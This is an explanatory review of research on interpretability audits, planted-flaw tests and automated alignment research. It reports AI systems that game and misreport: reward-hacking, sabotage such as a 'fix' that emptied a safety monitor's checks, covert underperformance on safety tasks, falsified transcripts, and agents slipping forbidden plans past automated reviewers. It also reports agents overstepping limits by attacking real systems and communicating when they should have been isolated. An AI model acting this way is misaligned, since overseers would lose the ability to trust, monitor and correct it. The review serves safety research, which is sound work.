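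## How well interpretability detects misalignment today

Interpretability tools can find some hidden flaws that ordinary questioning misses, but in the largest comparison so far, behavioural tools found more. Researchers have barely measured how often tools that read activations raise false alarms.

### A hidden objective and four teams of auditors

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes the blind test of March 2025, which used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that tried to please reward models instead of users. Researchers invented 52 biases, such as giving high scores to any recipe that includes chocolate, and trained the model on documents claiming that reward models have them. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the biases. It also exploited the other five, which suggested that it had learned a general aim and not just 47 habits. The researchers also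 trained it never to admit why it behaved this way.

Four teams investigated the model with different levels of access, without knowing about its hidden objective. Three of them found the objective. The fourth team did not, and it was the only one without access to the training data.

The most successful team needed one researcher and 90 minutes to find the crucial documents. It used a sparse autoencoder, software that rebuilds each activation from a few entries in a large learned dictionary of features. The researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with concerning behaviours, looked through the features that became active, and found one that responded to the documents about reward-model biases. Anthropic at first thought this was a way to extract knowledge the model was hiding. But when researchers searched the training data for text similar in meaning to that sentence, they found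 the documents just as easily.

The sparse autoencoder did better on a harder problem, explaining why the model put chocolate in an omelette recipe. Searching the training data for a chocolate omelette recipe turns up only other recipes. But while the model was writing one, features for reward-model biases were active alongside the cooking features. By switching the bias features on and off, the researchers showed that they caused the model to add chocolate.

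Anthropic concluded that the exercise did not settle whether interpretability helps audits in practice. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cite later work in which AI auditors could solve this case with a sparse autoencoder trained on the flawed model's own data, but not with one whose training data left out the documents about the biases. The autoencoder may have helped mainly by finding those documents. If so, it would be less useful on a model whose flaw didn't come from any particular document.

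### What happened to sparse autoencoders

In the same month, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes, a much simpler method, at detecting harmful requests to the open model Gemma 2 9B, including requests with added text meant to get past the model's refusals. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the model's activations and learns the weights from labelled examples. The team trained both kinds of detector on about 4,000 requests and tested them on about 3,900 others, which came from different sources and used different tricks.

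The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar requests. A detector that used a single feature from the sparse autoencoder couldn't fit even the training examples. One that used about 20 features fit them but did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar requests. Further training of the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half of that gap. A linear probe also did worse when it used the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activations, so the autoencoder was probably discarding relevant information.

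Linear probes also read activations, so this doesn't count against interpretability as a whole. But a probe needs labelled examples of what it should detect. Developers can easily collect harmful requests, while nobody has labelled examples of a new model's hidden aims. Sparse autoencoders need no labels, which is partly why they had looked promising for audits.

Smith and colleagues stopped giving priority to basic research on sparse autoencoders, and in December *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) described a wider change of strategy at the same team. Smith and colleagues still found sparse autoencoders useful for exploring data. For example, they had used the features to discover that the harmful and harmless requests differed in formatting, which a detector could have exploited. Even for exploring data, the advantage may be small, since *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*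 (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reported similar results on that kind of task with simple alternatives.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data with known features, because nobody knows the true features of a real language model. The autoencoders recovered only 9% of the features, though artificial data may be a poor guide to language models. Research on the method continues. In June 2026, for example, Kevin Der, Harish Kamath and Ben Thompson described a new variant in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*.

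### Where behavioural tools did better

Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models with planted flaws. These allow a fairer comparison because the same AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined every model with each tool. The models in the main set are all versions of Llama 3.3 70B, and the investigator made 16 attempts with each tool on each model.

The best tool had another AI model write many opening passages, which the flawed model continued as plain text, outside the usual chat format. It did not involve reading activations. This tool raised the investigator's success rate from 35.5% with ordinary chat to 58.0%. When the investigator had to write the openings itself, it did no better than with chat, and in two-thirds of those attempts it never used the tool.

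Interpretability tools helped on the easiest group, the models that had learned their flaws from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. On models that had learned their flaws from example conversations, the tools made almost no difference after the weaker training and lowered the success rate by 3.8 points after the stronger training. In that last group, no interpretability or behavioural tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

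A tool with a low average could still be a good second check if it found what other methods missed. Two of the published cases are discouraging. In the first, the investigator found a model's bias against AI regulation in only one of 16 attempts with chat. A sparse autoencoder raised that to eight, and a tool that answers questions about activations in words raised it to 14, but two behavioural tools reached 15. In the second, models gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. None of the interpretability tools helped. A behavioural tool that made the models write the user's messages succeeded in 15 attempts on one version and 14 on another, because the models invented users who worked at Anthropic.

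People can also catch some dangerous models without interpretability. Anthropic uses Claude to write research code, monitor other AI agents and help assess new models, so a model trying to sabotage the company could make its successor less safe. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested whether an audit would catch such a model. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless versions. An AI auditor held about 2,100 test conversations with each model, and Bowman, who did not know which models were which, had two hours to judge them from their outputs and written reasoning.

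Bowman classified all five models correctly and was more than 97% confident about each saboteur. Working alone, the AI auditor flagged only one saboteur. It almost always identified the sabotage in its notes on individual conversations, but lost this evidence when it summarised thousands of them, many of which showed milder misbehaviour. Bowman found the sabotage by reading the conversations with the highest scores for concerning behaviour. In one of them, the model had to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, and its supposed fix made the monitor's checks return nothing.

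The result is reassuring only about obvious sabotage. Treutlein and colleagues hadn't trained the saboteurs to hide, and the sabotage spread to some work unrelated to Anthropic, which made it easier to find. But the AI auditor had an unusually hard comparison to make, because even the two harmless models misbehaved more than the Claude models that Anthropic releases. Its scores would have exposed all three saboteurs if it had compared them with the released Sonnet 4.5.

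### Turning activations into text

Sparse autoencoders produce lists of features that someone still has to interpret. A natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, produces sentences. It consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study, and its training repeats four steps:

1. Researchers run text through the model under study and take one activation, *h*, from a chosen layer.
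2. One copy, the verbalizer, receives *h* in place of a word and writes a short description of it.
3. The other copy, the reconstructor, sees only the description and produces its best guess at the activation, *ĥ*.
4. The reconstruction error is the squared distance between the two, ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖². Training adjusts the reconstructor to reduce this error and rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to a small one.

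The idea is that a description has to contain much of the information in an activation if another model can rebuild the activation from it. To measure success, the researchers compared the average error with the error from always guessing the average activation:

Fraction of variance explained = 1 − (reconstruction error / error from guessing the average)

If guessing the average gives an error of 100 and the reconstructor reduces this to 30, the score is 0.7. The finished autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

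A description can score well without being true or even readable, because training doesn't check for either. The two copies could develop a private code. In some early experiments, the descriptions turned into garbled text while the score kept rising. The researchers now begin by training both copies on ordinary summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, and this has kept the descriptions readable. They also looked for a hidden code by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points or translating them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the plain meaning of the words.

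False statements are a bigger problem. When the model under study read a text about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Such a mistake can still help the reconstructor because it indicates roughly the right subject. Deleting true statements from descriptions worsened the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but deleting false statements on a related subject worsened it more than deleting irrelevant ones. The rate of false statements stayed about the same throughout training, even as reconstruction improved.

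A description can also leave out something important. If a concealed aim accounted for 1% of the variation in a model's activations, a verbalizer whose descriptions omitted it would lose at most about 0.01 from its score.

Researchers can't check the verbalizer's statements about the model's reasoning by reading the text, as they can with its statements about the text itself. The verbalizer is a whole language model, so it could also infer the model's probable reasoning from other information in the activation. The researchers therefore give more weight to themes than to details, especially themes that recur across neighbouring words, and look for independent evidence before relying on them.

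### What the descriptions revealed

During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions helped researchers explain behaviour they had already noticed. An early version sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions showed the model treating the user as a native Russian speaker long before it wrote any Russian. This led researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

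In another test, researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 beforehand and relied on that, rather than being deliberately deceptive. Deception appeared in the descriptions only when the model gave its answer. Feature tracing, a separate method, supported this account.

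In a test of whether the model would take destructive actions while coding, the descriptions also showed signs that it suspected it was being tested in 16% of cases, though it never said so. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the figure was 26% on a standard set of programming problems and under 1% in real conversations with users who had agreed to share their data. As one would expect, the figure generally fell when researchers made the tests more realistic, and rose or fell when they adjusted the model's activations towards or away from test awareness.

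These percentages are useful for comparing tests but don't measure how often the model suspected it was being tested. Researchers sampled 50 points in each response and counted the response if the description of any point mentioned a test, so sampling more points would probably have raised the figures. The tool also missed some suspicion that the model stated openly. In a test that gave the model a chance to blackmail an engineer, reading the descriptions revealed this suspicion less often than reading what the model wrote.

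METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 and doubted that the alignment assessment as a whole was sensitive enough. It thought the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results, and it pointed to minor misaligned behaviours that the assessment had missed.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reused the Claude 3.5 Haiku model from the March 2025 exercise to measure how often an AI agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, could find the motive behind the model's odd behaviour. Without access to the training data, the agent succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with a natural language autoencoder and less than 3% of the time without one, even when it had other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then read a description that linked this to known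 biases of reward models.

This is an improvement on the case that the team without training data failed to solve in 2025. But the researchers took the activations from a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. When they tried a later layer, the descriptions no longer mentioned reward models. Auditors of a new model wouldn't know in advance which layer to read. Training data was also still a better source. An auditor that could search the collection containing the invented documents did well without the autoencoder, and adding the autoencoder didn't improve its results.

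A success rate of 12% to 15% is far too low to certify a successor. Repeating the audit could help. If each attempt independently succeeded 13% of the time, ten attempts would have about a 75% chance of producing at least one success. But someone would then have to identify the one or two correct reports among the ten, which might be difficult if the others were also plausible.

The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens, or word pieces, for each activation, so reading every activation takes too much compute to be practical for conversations longer than about ten thousand tokens. Since the verbalizer starts as a copy of the model it reads, it may also be unable to describe anything that the model itself can't put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, which other interpretability methods might still detect. They also think a verbalizer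 may report honestly where the original model would not, because the verbalizer's training rewards complete descriptions.

### Investigating real incidents

In July 2026, Anthropic said that Claude models had attacked real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations because they believed they were in a simulation. The models had written this repeatedly in their reasoning. In September, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) withdrew that explanation and said the company shouldn't have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said it believed.

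Investigators examined the models' activations and also reran the models from chosen points in each incident, sometimes after changing the evidence the models saw. The reruns were more informative. When investigators made it clearer to Claude Mythos 5 that its surroundings were real, it acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Copies of the model that saw the same evidence without the preceding events were much more likely to judge it real. The activations only "weakly suggested" that some of the model's statements were more confident than its internal state, or inconsistent with it.

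Anthropic had not foreseen misbehaviour this serious from its pre-release audits, even though its recent system cards all include interpretability evidence. It had never tested a model on a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no legitimate solution. Better interpretability alone would not have solved this problem, because auditors can only read activations from situations that somebody has thought to create.

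One result supports looking beyond what models write. Anthropic tested new monitors that read chains of thought, and they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real. A tool that reads activations might be less affected by such reasoning, though in this case the activations gave only weak evidence.

Outside investigators had to rely on text to study another incident that July, in which AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI published its own findings on August 26. METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) the same day, written with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

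The outside team spent six days at OpenAI and was able to answer many of the important questions from text alone. It had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. The team used these to work out that roughly 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate when they should have been isolated, that about 700 of them joined the attack, and that they were mainly trying to learn how the test scored them.

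The transcripts were not fully reliable, however. The agents had researched ways to falsify them, and METR found small falsifications in about 7% of those it evaluated. The investigators also had so much text to review that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. Activations might not have solved the falsification problem. Investigators usually have to recover them by running the transcript through the model again, so if an agent had changed the text, the activations would be wrong too.

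*Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes METR's statement that it couldn't query the main model in this case and that OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. Henry found no mention of activations or interpretability in METR's report or in OpenAI's. OpenAI may have looked at activations without reporting it, since its leaders were talking to Goodfire that summer while staff tried to understand the breaches. Henry also quotes OpenAI's statement that its chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in if it had been running. If so, the first gap was that OpenAI wasn't running a behavioural check it already had.

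METR now wants investigators of such incidents to be able to run every model involved, according to The Decoder. They could then do reruns like Anthropic's, which have so far shown more about what a model believed than studying its activations has.

### What planted flaws cannot show

Planted flaws let researchers calculate a success rate because they know the right answer. The four studies of planted flaws say much less about false alarms, since only one of them included sound models:

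| Study | Flawed models | Sound models | Result with interpretability | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2025 | 1 | None | Three of four teams succeeded, with various tools | No separate figure without interpretability |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | 56 | None | 46.9% on the easiest group | 40.2% on that group with ordinary chat |
| Treutlein and colleagues | 3 | 2 | Not used | A person with an AI auditor got all five right |
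| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | 1 | None | 12–15% | Under 3% without the new tool |

None of the four studies shows how often an interpretability tool would make an aligned model look misaligned, because the only one that included aligned models did not use interpretability. The closest figure is for test awareness, which the natural language autoencoder reported in two of 50 real coding conversations. Both conversations turned out to be about designing tests.

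*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* gives further evidence that planted flaws are unusually easy to locate inside a model. One of its methods compares a model before and after researchers train a behaviour into it, and isolates the behaviour by keeping only the largest component of the change. If a flaw developed during ordinary training, developers might have no otherwise identical model without the flaw to use for comparison.

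A planted flaw often comes with an explanation. The Claude 3.5 Haiku model was trained on documents that named the biases it exploited, and the successful descriptions repeated that explanation. Nobody planted the biased reasoning in Claude Mythos 5, and when Anthropic looked for its origin, it found no single cause in the training data.

Concealment may also differ, because researchers train planted-flaw models not to confess, whereas a capable deceptive model might decide when to hide and misbehave only when it was sure the situation was real. Treutlein and colleagues say a saboteur could get through their audit this way. Tests on their overt saboteurs and the other planted-flaw models don't show whether a tool that reads activations would still find such a model's aim while it was behaving well.

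## The argument that interpretability cannot mature without AI help

Waiting for interpretability to mature before relying on AI-assisted alignment research makes sense only if interpretability can mature without AI help. Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, and he expected millions of circuits. At one minute per concept, labelling a billion concepts would take about 8,300 years of full-time work, and researchers would have to label the next model's concepts too. Labelling the 30 million features that Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet would take about 250 years at the same rate. A large company could hire 250 people to do that in a year, but the labels wouldn't explain how the features work together.

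If AI systems alone can do this much work, a rule against relying on AI for alignment research until interpretability is mature could become a permanent ban. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* similarly argues that if alignment research in general needs a lot of labour quickly, people may be too slow and too few to supply it, and developers would have to hold AI capabilities back a great deal to give them time.

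The strength of the argument depends on what counts as mature. A complete account of a large model almost certainly needs AI labour, whereas the probe for harmful requests that Smith and colleagues trained needed only about 4,000 examples. It also depends on whether anyone can check the AI's work. People who want interpretability to mature first already allow AI work that somebody checks, so if checking is possible, they can accept a lot of AI help without giving up their position. If it is not, AI systems will produce many explanations that nobody has good reason to believe.

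### OpenAI's neuron explanations

OpenAI automated a small part of this work in May 2023. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to explain each neuron in the much smaller GPT-2. Their method had three steps:

1. Explain: GPT-4 receives passages of text, with the neuron's activation on each word or piece of a word, and writes a short explanation of what the neuron responds to.
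2. Simulate: GPT-4 receives the explanation without the real activations and predicts how strongly the neuron will activate on each piece of text.
3. Score: software compares the predictions with the real activations. The score is close to 1 if the two rise and fall together, and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

If the explanation is "words for boats" but the neuron responds to punctuation, the predictions will be wrong and the score will be low. So nobody has to accept GPT-4's explanations without checking them, and the argument for AI labour depends on this.

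The results were poor. Just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons, or about one in 300, had explanations that scored at least 0.8. Most of those neurons weren't very interesting. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than people did and that the method worked poorly on larger models. Scores rose when a more capable model wrote the explanations, or when GPT-4 generated counterexamples and revised its first explanation.

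A good score on this automatic check also meant less than it seemed to, because the method described which text a neuron responded to and ignored the neuron's effect on the rest of the network. A neuron that activates on full stops, for example, might help capitalize the next word or count sentences. Later tests found high error rates in the most confident explanations, and intervening on the neurons had little or none of the effect that the explanations implied.

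### What agents do now

By late 2025, general-purpose coding agents such as Claude Code could carry out interpretability research on request, according to *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tan, 2025). Someone could ask an agent to find a particular circuit in a particular model, and it would run the experiments. Chenhao Tan, who builds agents to do interpretability research, calls the field "a dream problem for research agents". The experiments need only a model and some computing power, and researchers can test many findings by switching off part of the network and seeing what changes.

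How well agents do depends heavily on the task. In Arora and colleagues' pipeline, language models were about as good as people at describing what groups of features respond to. Agents that Anthropic built in July 2025 to run alignment audits uncovered hidden goals in its tests. But when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave an agent a natural language autoencoder and no training data, the agent found a planted motive at most 15% of the time.

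The most optimistic figures come from Nick Cammarata, who started OpenAI's neuron project and now works at Goodfire. About 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by that project's most generous measure. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he estimates that about 90% of the "neuron poles" in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job. (A pole is either the positive or the negative direction in which a neuron can activate.) Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand the remaining 2–4%. He reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters.

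Cammarata thinks researchers, himself included, misread the early evidence for superposition. When a neuron responded to several seemingly unrelated things, they concluded that the network was packing concepts together arbitrarily. He now thinks most such neurons started by detecting one thing and then came to detect others related to it. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might well think these were unrelated.

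If Cammarata is right, researchers can study a network's own neurons instead of training sparse autoencoders, which add errors of their own. They would also have far fewer things to label. A model with a million neurons has two million poles, which one person could label in about 17 years at a minute each, so a small team could do it by hand. That would weaken the claim that interpretability needs AI labour, at least for labelling. But he recommends running experiments "at agentic scale", because researchers still have to test the explanations and work out how neurons combine into circuits.

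He calls all this a working hypothesis. The 1.7% and the 90% come from different models, tools and definitions, so they don't measure progress on a single scale. The 90% also depends on how one treats weak activations and what one counts as a single job. One of his tools listed several unrelated jobs for a neuron that responds to the Titanic. In many of those cases the next word was "boat", which the tool missed because it used only the preceding text. Even if only 2% of poles remain unexplained, a model with a million neurons would have 40,000 unexplained poles. A concealed aim could involve some of those, or an unusual combination of neurons that each look ordinary.

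### Whether software can check the work

One published proposal describes how software could distinguish good interpretability research from bad. An AI agent invents an interpretability method and applies it to a model. A second agent then answers questions about that model, once with the results and once without them. The first agent's reward depends on how much the method improved the answers and how much computation it saved.

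Suitable questions take a lot of work to answer by testing the model's behaviour, but software can verify the answers. One example is how well the model could do a task if given the best possible prompt. A long search can settle this once, and software can then grade any number of methods against the result. The first agent never sees the questions used for grading, so its method has to work on questions in general. The proposal suggests that about 25 tasks would be enough to start with.

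The scheme leaves out questions that only another AI model could grade, because the agent would learn to exploit the grader's biases. This excludes some of the most important questions, such as in which situations a model would behave badly, since recognising bad behaviour usually requires an AI judge.

The proposal therefore depends on methods developed on gradable questions also working on questions that can't be graded. This seems plausible for telling whether a model is failing a task on purpose, since a method that can estimate a model's best performance must already have found the parts of the network that matter for performance. It is much less plausible for detecting a long-term hidden goal if the training questions all concern short texts, and hidden goals are the main reason some people want interpretability to come first.

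The proposal forecasts a 5% chance that automated research will produce a complete account of a network and a 35% chance that it will produce a substantial but partial one. It gives a 25% chance to a collection of task-specific tools that offer people no systematic insight, and a 15% chance to better behavioural methods outperforming interpretability on every task. It predicts automation between 2027 and 2030, and assumes AI systems that can match scientists at leading AI companies on well-defined tasks lasting a month. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) reports early evidence that it cannot.

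Tan's experience suggests that checking interpretability agents is harder than running them. He is building MechEvalAgent with Xiaoyan Bai and Ari Holtzman to review the work of these agents. Each interpretability agent must submit its plan, code and findings. MechEvalAgent then checks whether the code follows the plan, whether another agent can reproduce the results, and whether the findings help predict what happens in new cases.

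Some agents reported switching off parts of a network to test a finding when their code had not done so. One wrote a "validation" step that only checked whether a component was on the list the agent had been given. A reviewer can catch these faults by reading and running the code. Checking whether a finding generalizes is much harder, because even human reviewers disagree about whether it should carry over to other tasks, other models or only similar situations. Tan believes that automation won't advance interpretability unless evaluation is partly automated too, and he admits that his team doesn't know how to evaluate MechEvalAgent.

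This objection doesn't defeat the proposal for questions with known answers, since those need no agent to evaluate them. But it applies to everything else, including whether a method that does well on those questions can be trusted to find a hidden goal.

People can't easily fill the gap by reading the agents' work. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three cases at the research organisation Arcadia Impact. Each run produced a couple of hundred sets of code changes, described in dense jargon, and researchers who read them often got the wrong impression. The agents also sometimes cheated brazenly, and it was hard to predict when.

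Checking a random sample works better for simple labels, but it can still miss important mistakes. In 50 hours, a person could spend a minute on each of 3,000 labels. If all 3,000 were correct, the person could be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 of all the labels was wrong. Among a billion labels, that would still allow up to a million mistakes, and one of them might be the label on a feature for deceiving developers. The mistakes might also be concentrated on such features. Bowkis and colleagues point out that AI agents' errors are correlated because the agents share weights, training processes and data. They also argue that automated research could make a dangerous model look safe even if no agent intended it.

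An agent might also hold back deliberately. In March 2025, Anthropic reported that its models could spoil machine learning experiments without simple AI monitors noticing. SnipVote's *GPT-6 Astra sabotages AI safety efforts* (2026) summarises an OpenAI report that GPT-6 Astra covertly underperformed on tasks presented as safety research. A score can show that an agent's method is bad, but not that the agent could have produced a better one.

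### Ten failures with reliable scores

AI agents have done well on alignment problems where researchers can score the results. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents work on training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision, a problem Burns and colleagues had studied at OpenAI. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* reports that nine agents working in parallel for a combined 800 hours recovered 97% of the performance gap on a chat dataset, at a cost of about $18,000.

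The experiment by Chen and colleagues covered more ground. For each of ten failures, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked for up to 48 hours on a small open model, building on one another's results. The researchers measured progress on each benchmark by how much of the distance to a perfect score the agents had closed:

Fraction closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

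They combined the three to five benchmarks for each failure with a geometric mean, which is low if any fraction is low. Fractions of 90%, 90% and 10% have an ordinary average of 63% but a geometric mean of 43%. An agent therefore couldn't do well if it neglected a difficult benchmark.

The share of the gap closed by the best methods ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants. The methods also worked on larger models and almost always improved results on Petri, an automated audit that puts a model through adversarial conversations.

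Some of the agents' methods drew on earlier interpretability research. On jailbreaks, agents combined safety training with edits to a direction in the model's activations that controls refusal. On sycophancy, they adjusted activations to get less sycophantic answers, then trained the model on those answers. This is a small example of interpretability and AI-assisted alignment research complementing each other.

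The comparison with 28 human researchers is less impressive than it sounds. On deception, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on average and people's ideas 20%, but the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal. The agents could also submit about 150 methods and keep the best, whereas people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. Chen and colleagues, who don't treat this as a direct comparison, see it as evidence for a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for the human researchers.

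The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Usually they resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score, but some disguised forbidden plans to get them past the automated reviewer. No cheating attempt became a reported result. But the monitor relied partly on the agents' written reasoning, and the agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. It closed 65% of the gap in about 60 hours, compared with 72% for the released model. Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same Petri audit that produced these figures, so the result is weak evidence about alignment in general. More fundamentally, every score in the experiment measures behaviour, so a model that had only learned to hide a failure could also score well.

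### Judging which research to do

Agents that can search for a method can't necessarily identify which problems are worth working on. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could recognise good safety research proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals. Ten safety researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test used 92 pairs of these proposals in which a researcher was strongly confident and had scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. The models had to pick the proposal the researcher preferred.

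Claude Fable 5 chose correctly 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. No other model did detectably better than chance. Random guessing on 92 pairs scores between about 40% and 60% 19 times out of 20, so Fable 5's result is barely outside that range. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, argues that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has very high intelligence but very low wisdom. He says it solves extremely hard problems and is very good at producing what an AI grader will like, but struggles to work out what the user wanted.

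Some of the models' errors may be easy to fix. Swapping the order of the two proposals could shift a model's confidence by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, although researchers were told not to focus on this. Hiding the question improved accuracy by 17 points, though on only 18 pairs.

The human standard is uncertain. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* calculated that researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and the published schedule supports this. Before the discussions and filtering, researchers agreed with one another 53% of the time. This counts somewhat against Leike's view that judging alignment research is much easier than producing it, although he was thinking mainly of finished papers, and a proposal has no results to judge. Because the standard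 is uncertain, a model with better judgment than the researchers could also get a low score for disagreeing with them.

AI does much better when experiments settle who was right. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models and 24 human experts eight open-ended problems in AI research and measured how much computing their experiments needed to reach a given result. A separate agent wrote the code, so the test measured the choice of experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Since December 2025, the best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months. But Sherburn chose the problems, so *TasteVal* didn't test the ability to choose them, which *TASTE* comes closer to testing.

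Two studies from other fields disagree on where AI judgment fails. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models produced better study designs than those in a leading political scientist's published work, but mostly failed to pick better questions. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, had models read research published up to 2025 and propose what to do next, then compared the proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. That comparison penalises good ideas that nobody published that year, so it is weaker evidence about quality than running the experiments.

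### Which work AI can take on first

Software can score some interpretability work, but other work needs judgment. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) lists auditing games and tests that give access to a model's internals among the tasks that developers could delegate even to AI systems they don't trust, because anyone can measure the result. People would still decide which measures are worth improving and interpret surprising results.

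Developers therefore don't need mature interpretability before they use AI agents to improve it. For example, an agent could adjust a tool to find more of the flaws that Sheshadri and colleagues planted in their 56 models, and developers could use the detection rate to check whether it had succeeded. But they would have to make sure the improvement wasn't luck. Suppose an agent tries 150 versions of a tool that are all equally good and detect half of all flaws. If it tests each version once on every model, the highest-scoring one will appear to detect about two-thirds. Developers could catch this error by testing that version on new models, so people would have to keep planting flaws in models that the agents hadn't used.

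It takes judgment to decide whether success on planted flaws will carry over to a real hidden aim. Interpretability may be unable to mature without good AI judgment, but this argument for AI help is no evidence that the judgment is good. For now, models can barely predict which proposals safety researchers prefer, and the researchers often disagree with each other.

Models may improve quickly at this, as they have on Sherburn's tasks. But a high score on *TASTE* would show only that a model can predict what safety researchers would choose. A deceptively aligned model could learn to do that too, so developers would need other evidence before letting a model choose research without review.

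## Plans for developing the two together in stages

Staged plans try to collect that evidence gradually, beginning with AI work that people can already check. The details differ, but the plans generally follow a loop. A limited AI assistant improves an interpretability tool, people validate the tool on models with deliberately planted flaws, and developers use it to examine the next, more capable assistant. If that assistant passes, developers rely on it for one more kind of task, such as grading results in addition to running experiments, and it starts work on the next version of the tool.

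| Step | What has to be true | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| An assistant improves the tool | It can do the work and isn't sabotaging it or holding back its best ideas | Progress stalls, or detection improves only on the models the assistant practised on |
| People validate the tool | They built the test models themselves, the assistant hasn't seen them, and the flaws resemble real ones | The tool finds planted flaws and misses real ones |
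| Developers examine the next assistant | The tool still works on the new model, and nobody has trained the model to pass | A misaligned assistant gets a clean result |
| Reliance rises by one rung | Developers can withdraw it before an error does much harm | Other work already depends on the error when someone finds it |

Examining the next assistant is the most dangerous step because failure there looks exactly like success.

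The loop could break the deadlock in which people wait for tools that only AI can build, because each round only needs a tool good enough for the next. But it can also stall. *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (2025) points out that schemes in which a weak system supervises a stronger one assume the weak system can give useful feedback on at least some examples, which may not always be true. It also notes that recursive reward modelling removes people after the first round. The loop instead needs people to supply new test models every round, which will probably be the slowest part.

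### Starting with research that experiments can check

Carlsmith sorts alignment research by how people judge it. Some of it aims to improve a number, such as how often a model cheats on its tasks. Much of the rest, including most interpretability, resembles ordinary science, where people can test a claim with another experiment. In conceptual research, such as working out how a future model might go wrong or whether a safety argument holds together, people can do little except think and argue, and they have a poor record of reaching agreement that way, as in philosophy.

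He would automate experimental research first, then use a huge amount of it to find better ways of judging conceptual research. For example, developers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then ask physicists from other fields to reproduce those results with the model's help. If the physicists succeeded, people might also be able to supervise conceptual alignment research that they couldn't judge alone.

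This looks circular, because building an AI system that can do conceptual research might require a lot of conceptual research. Carlsmith replies that people wouldn't necessarily need to do much physics to build an AI system that can do physics. He concedes that people would still have to do some conceptual work themselves to argue that the research system is safe. They would probably have to do most of it, because current models can barely pick the safety proposals that experts prefer.

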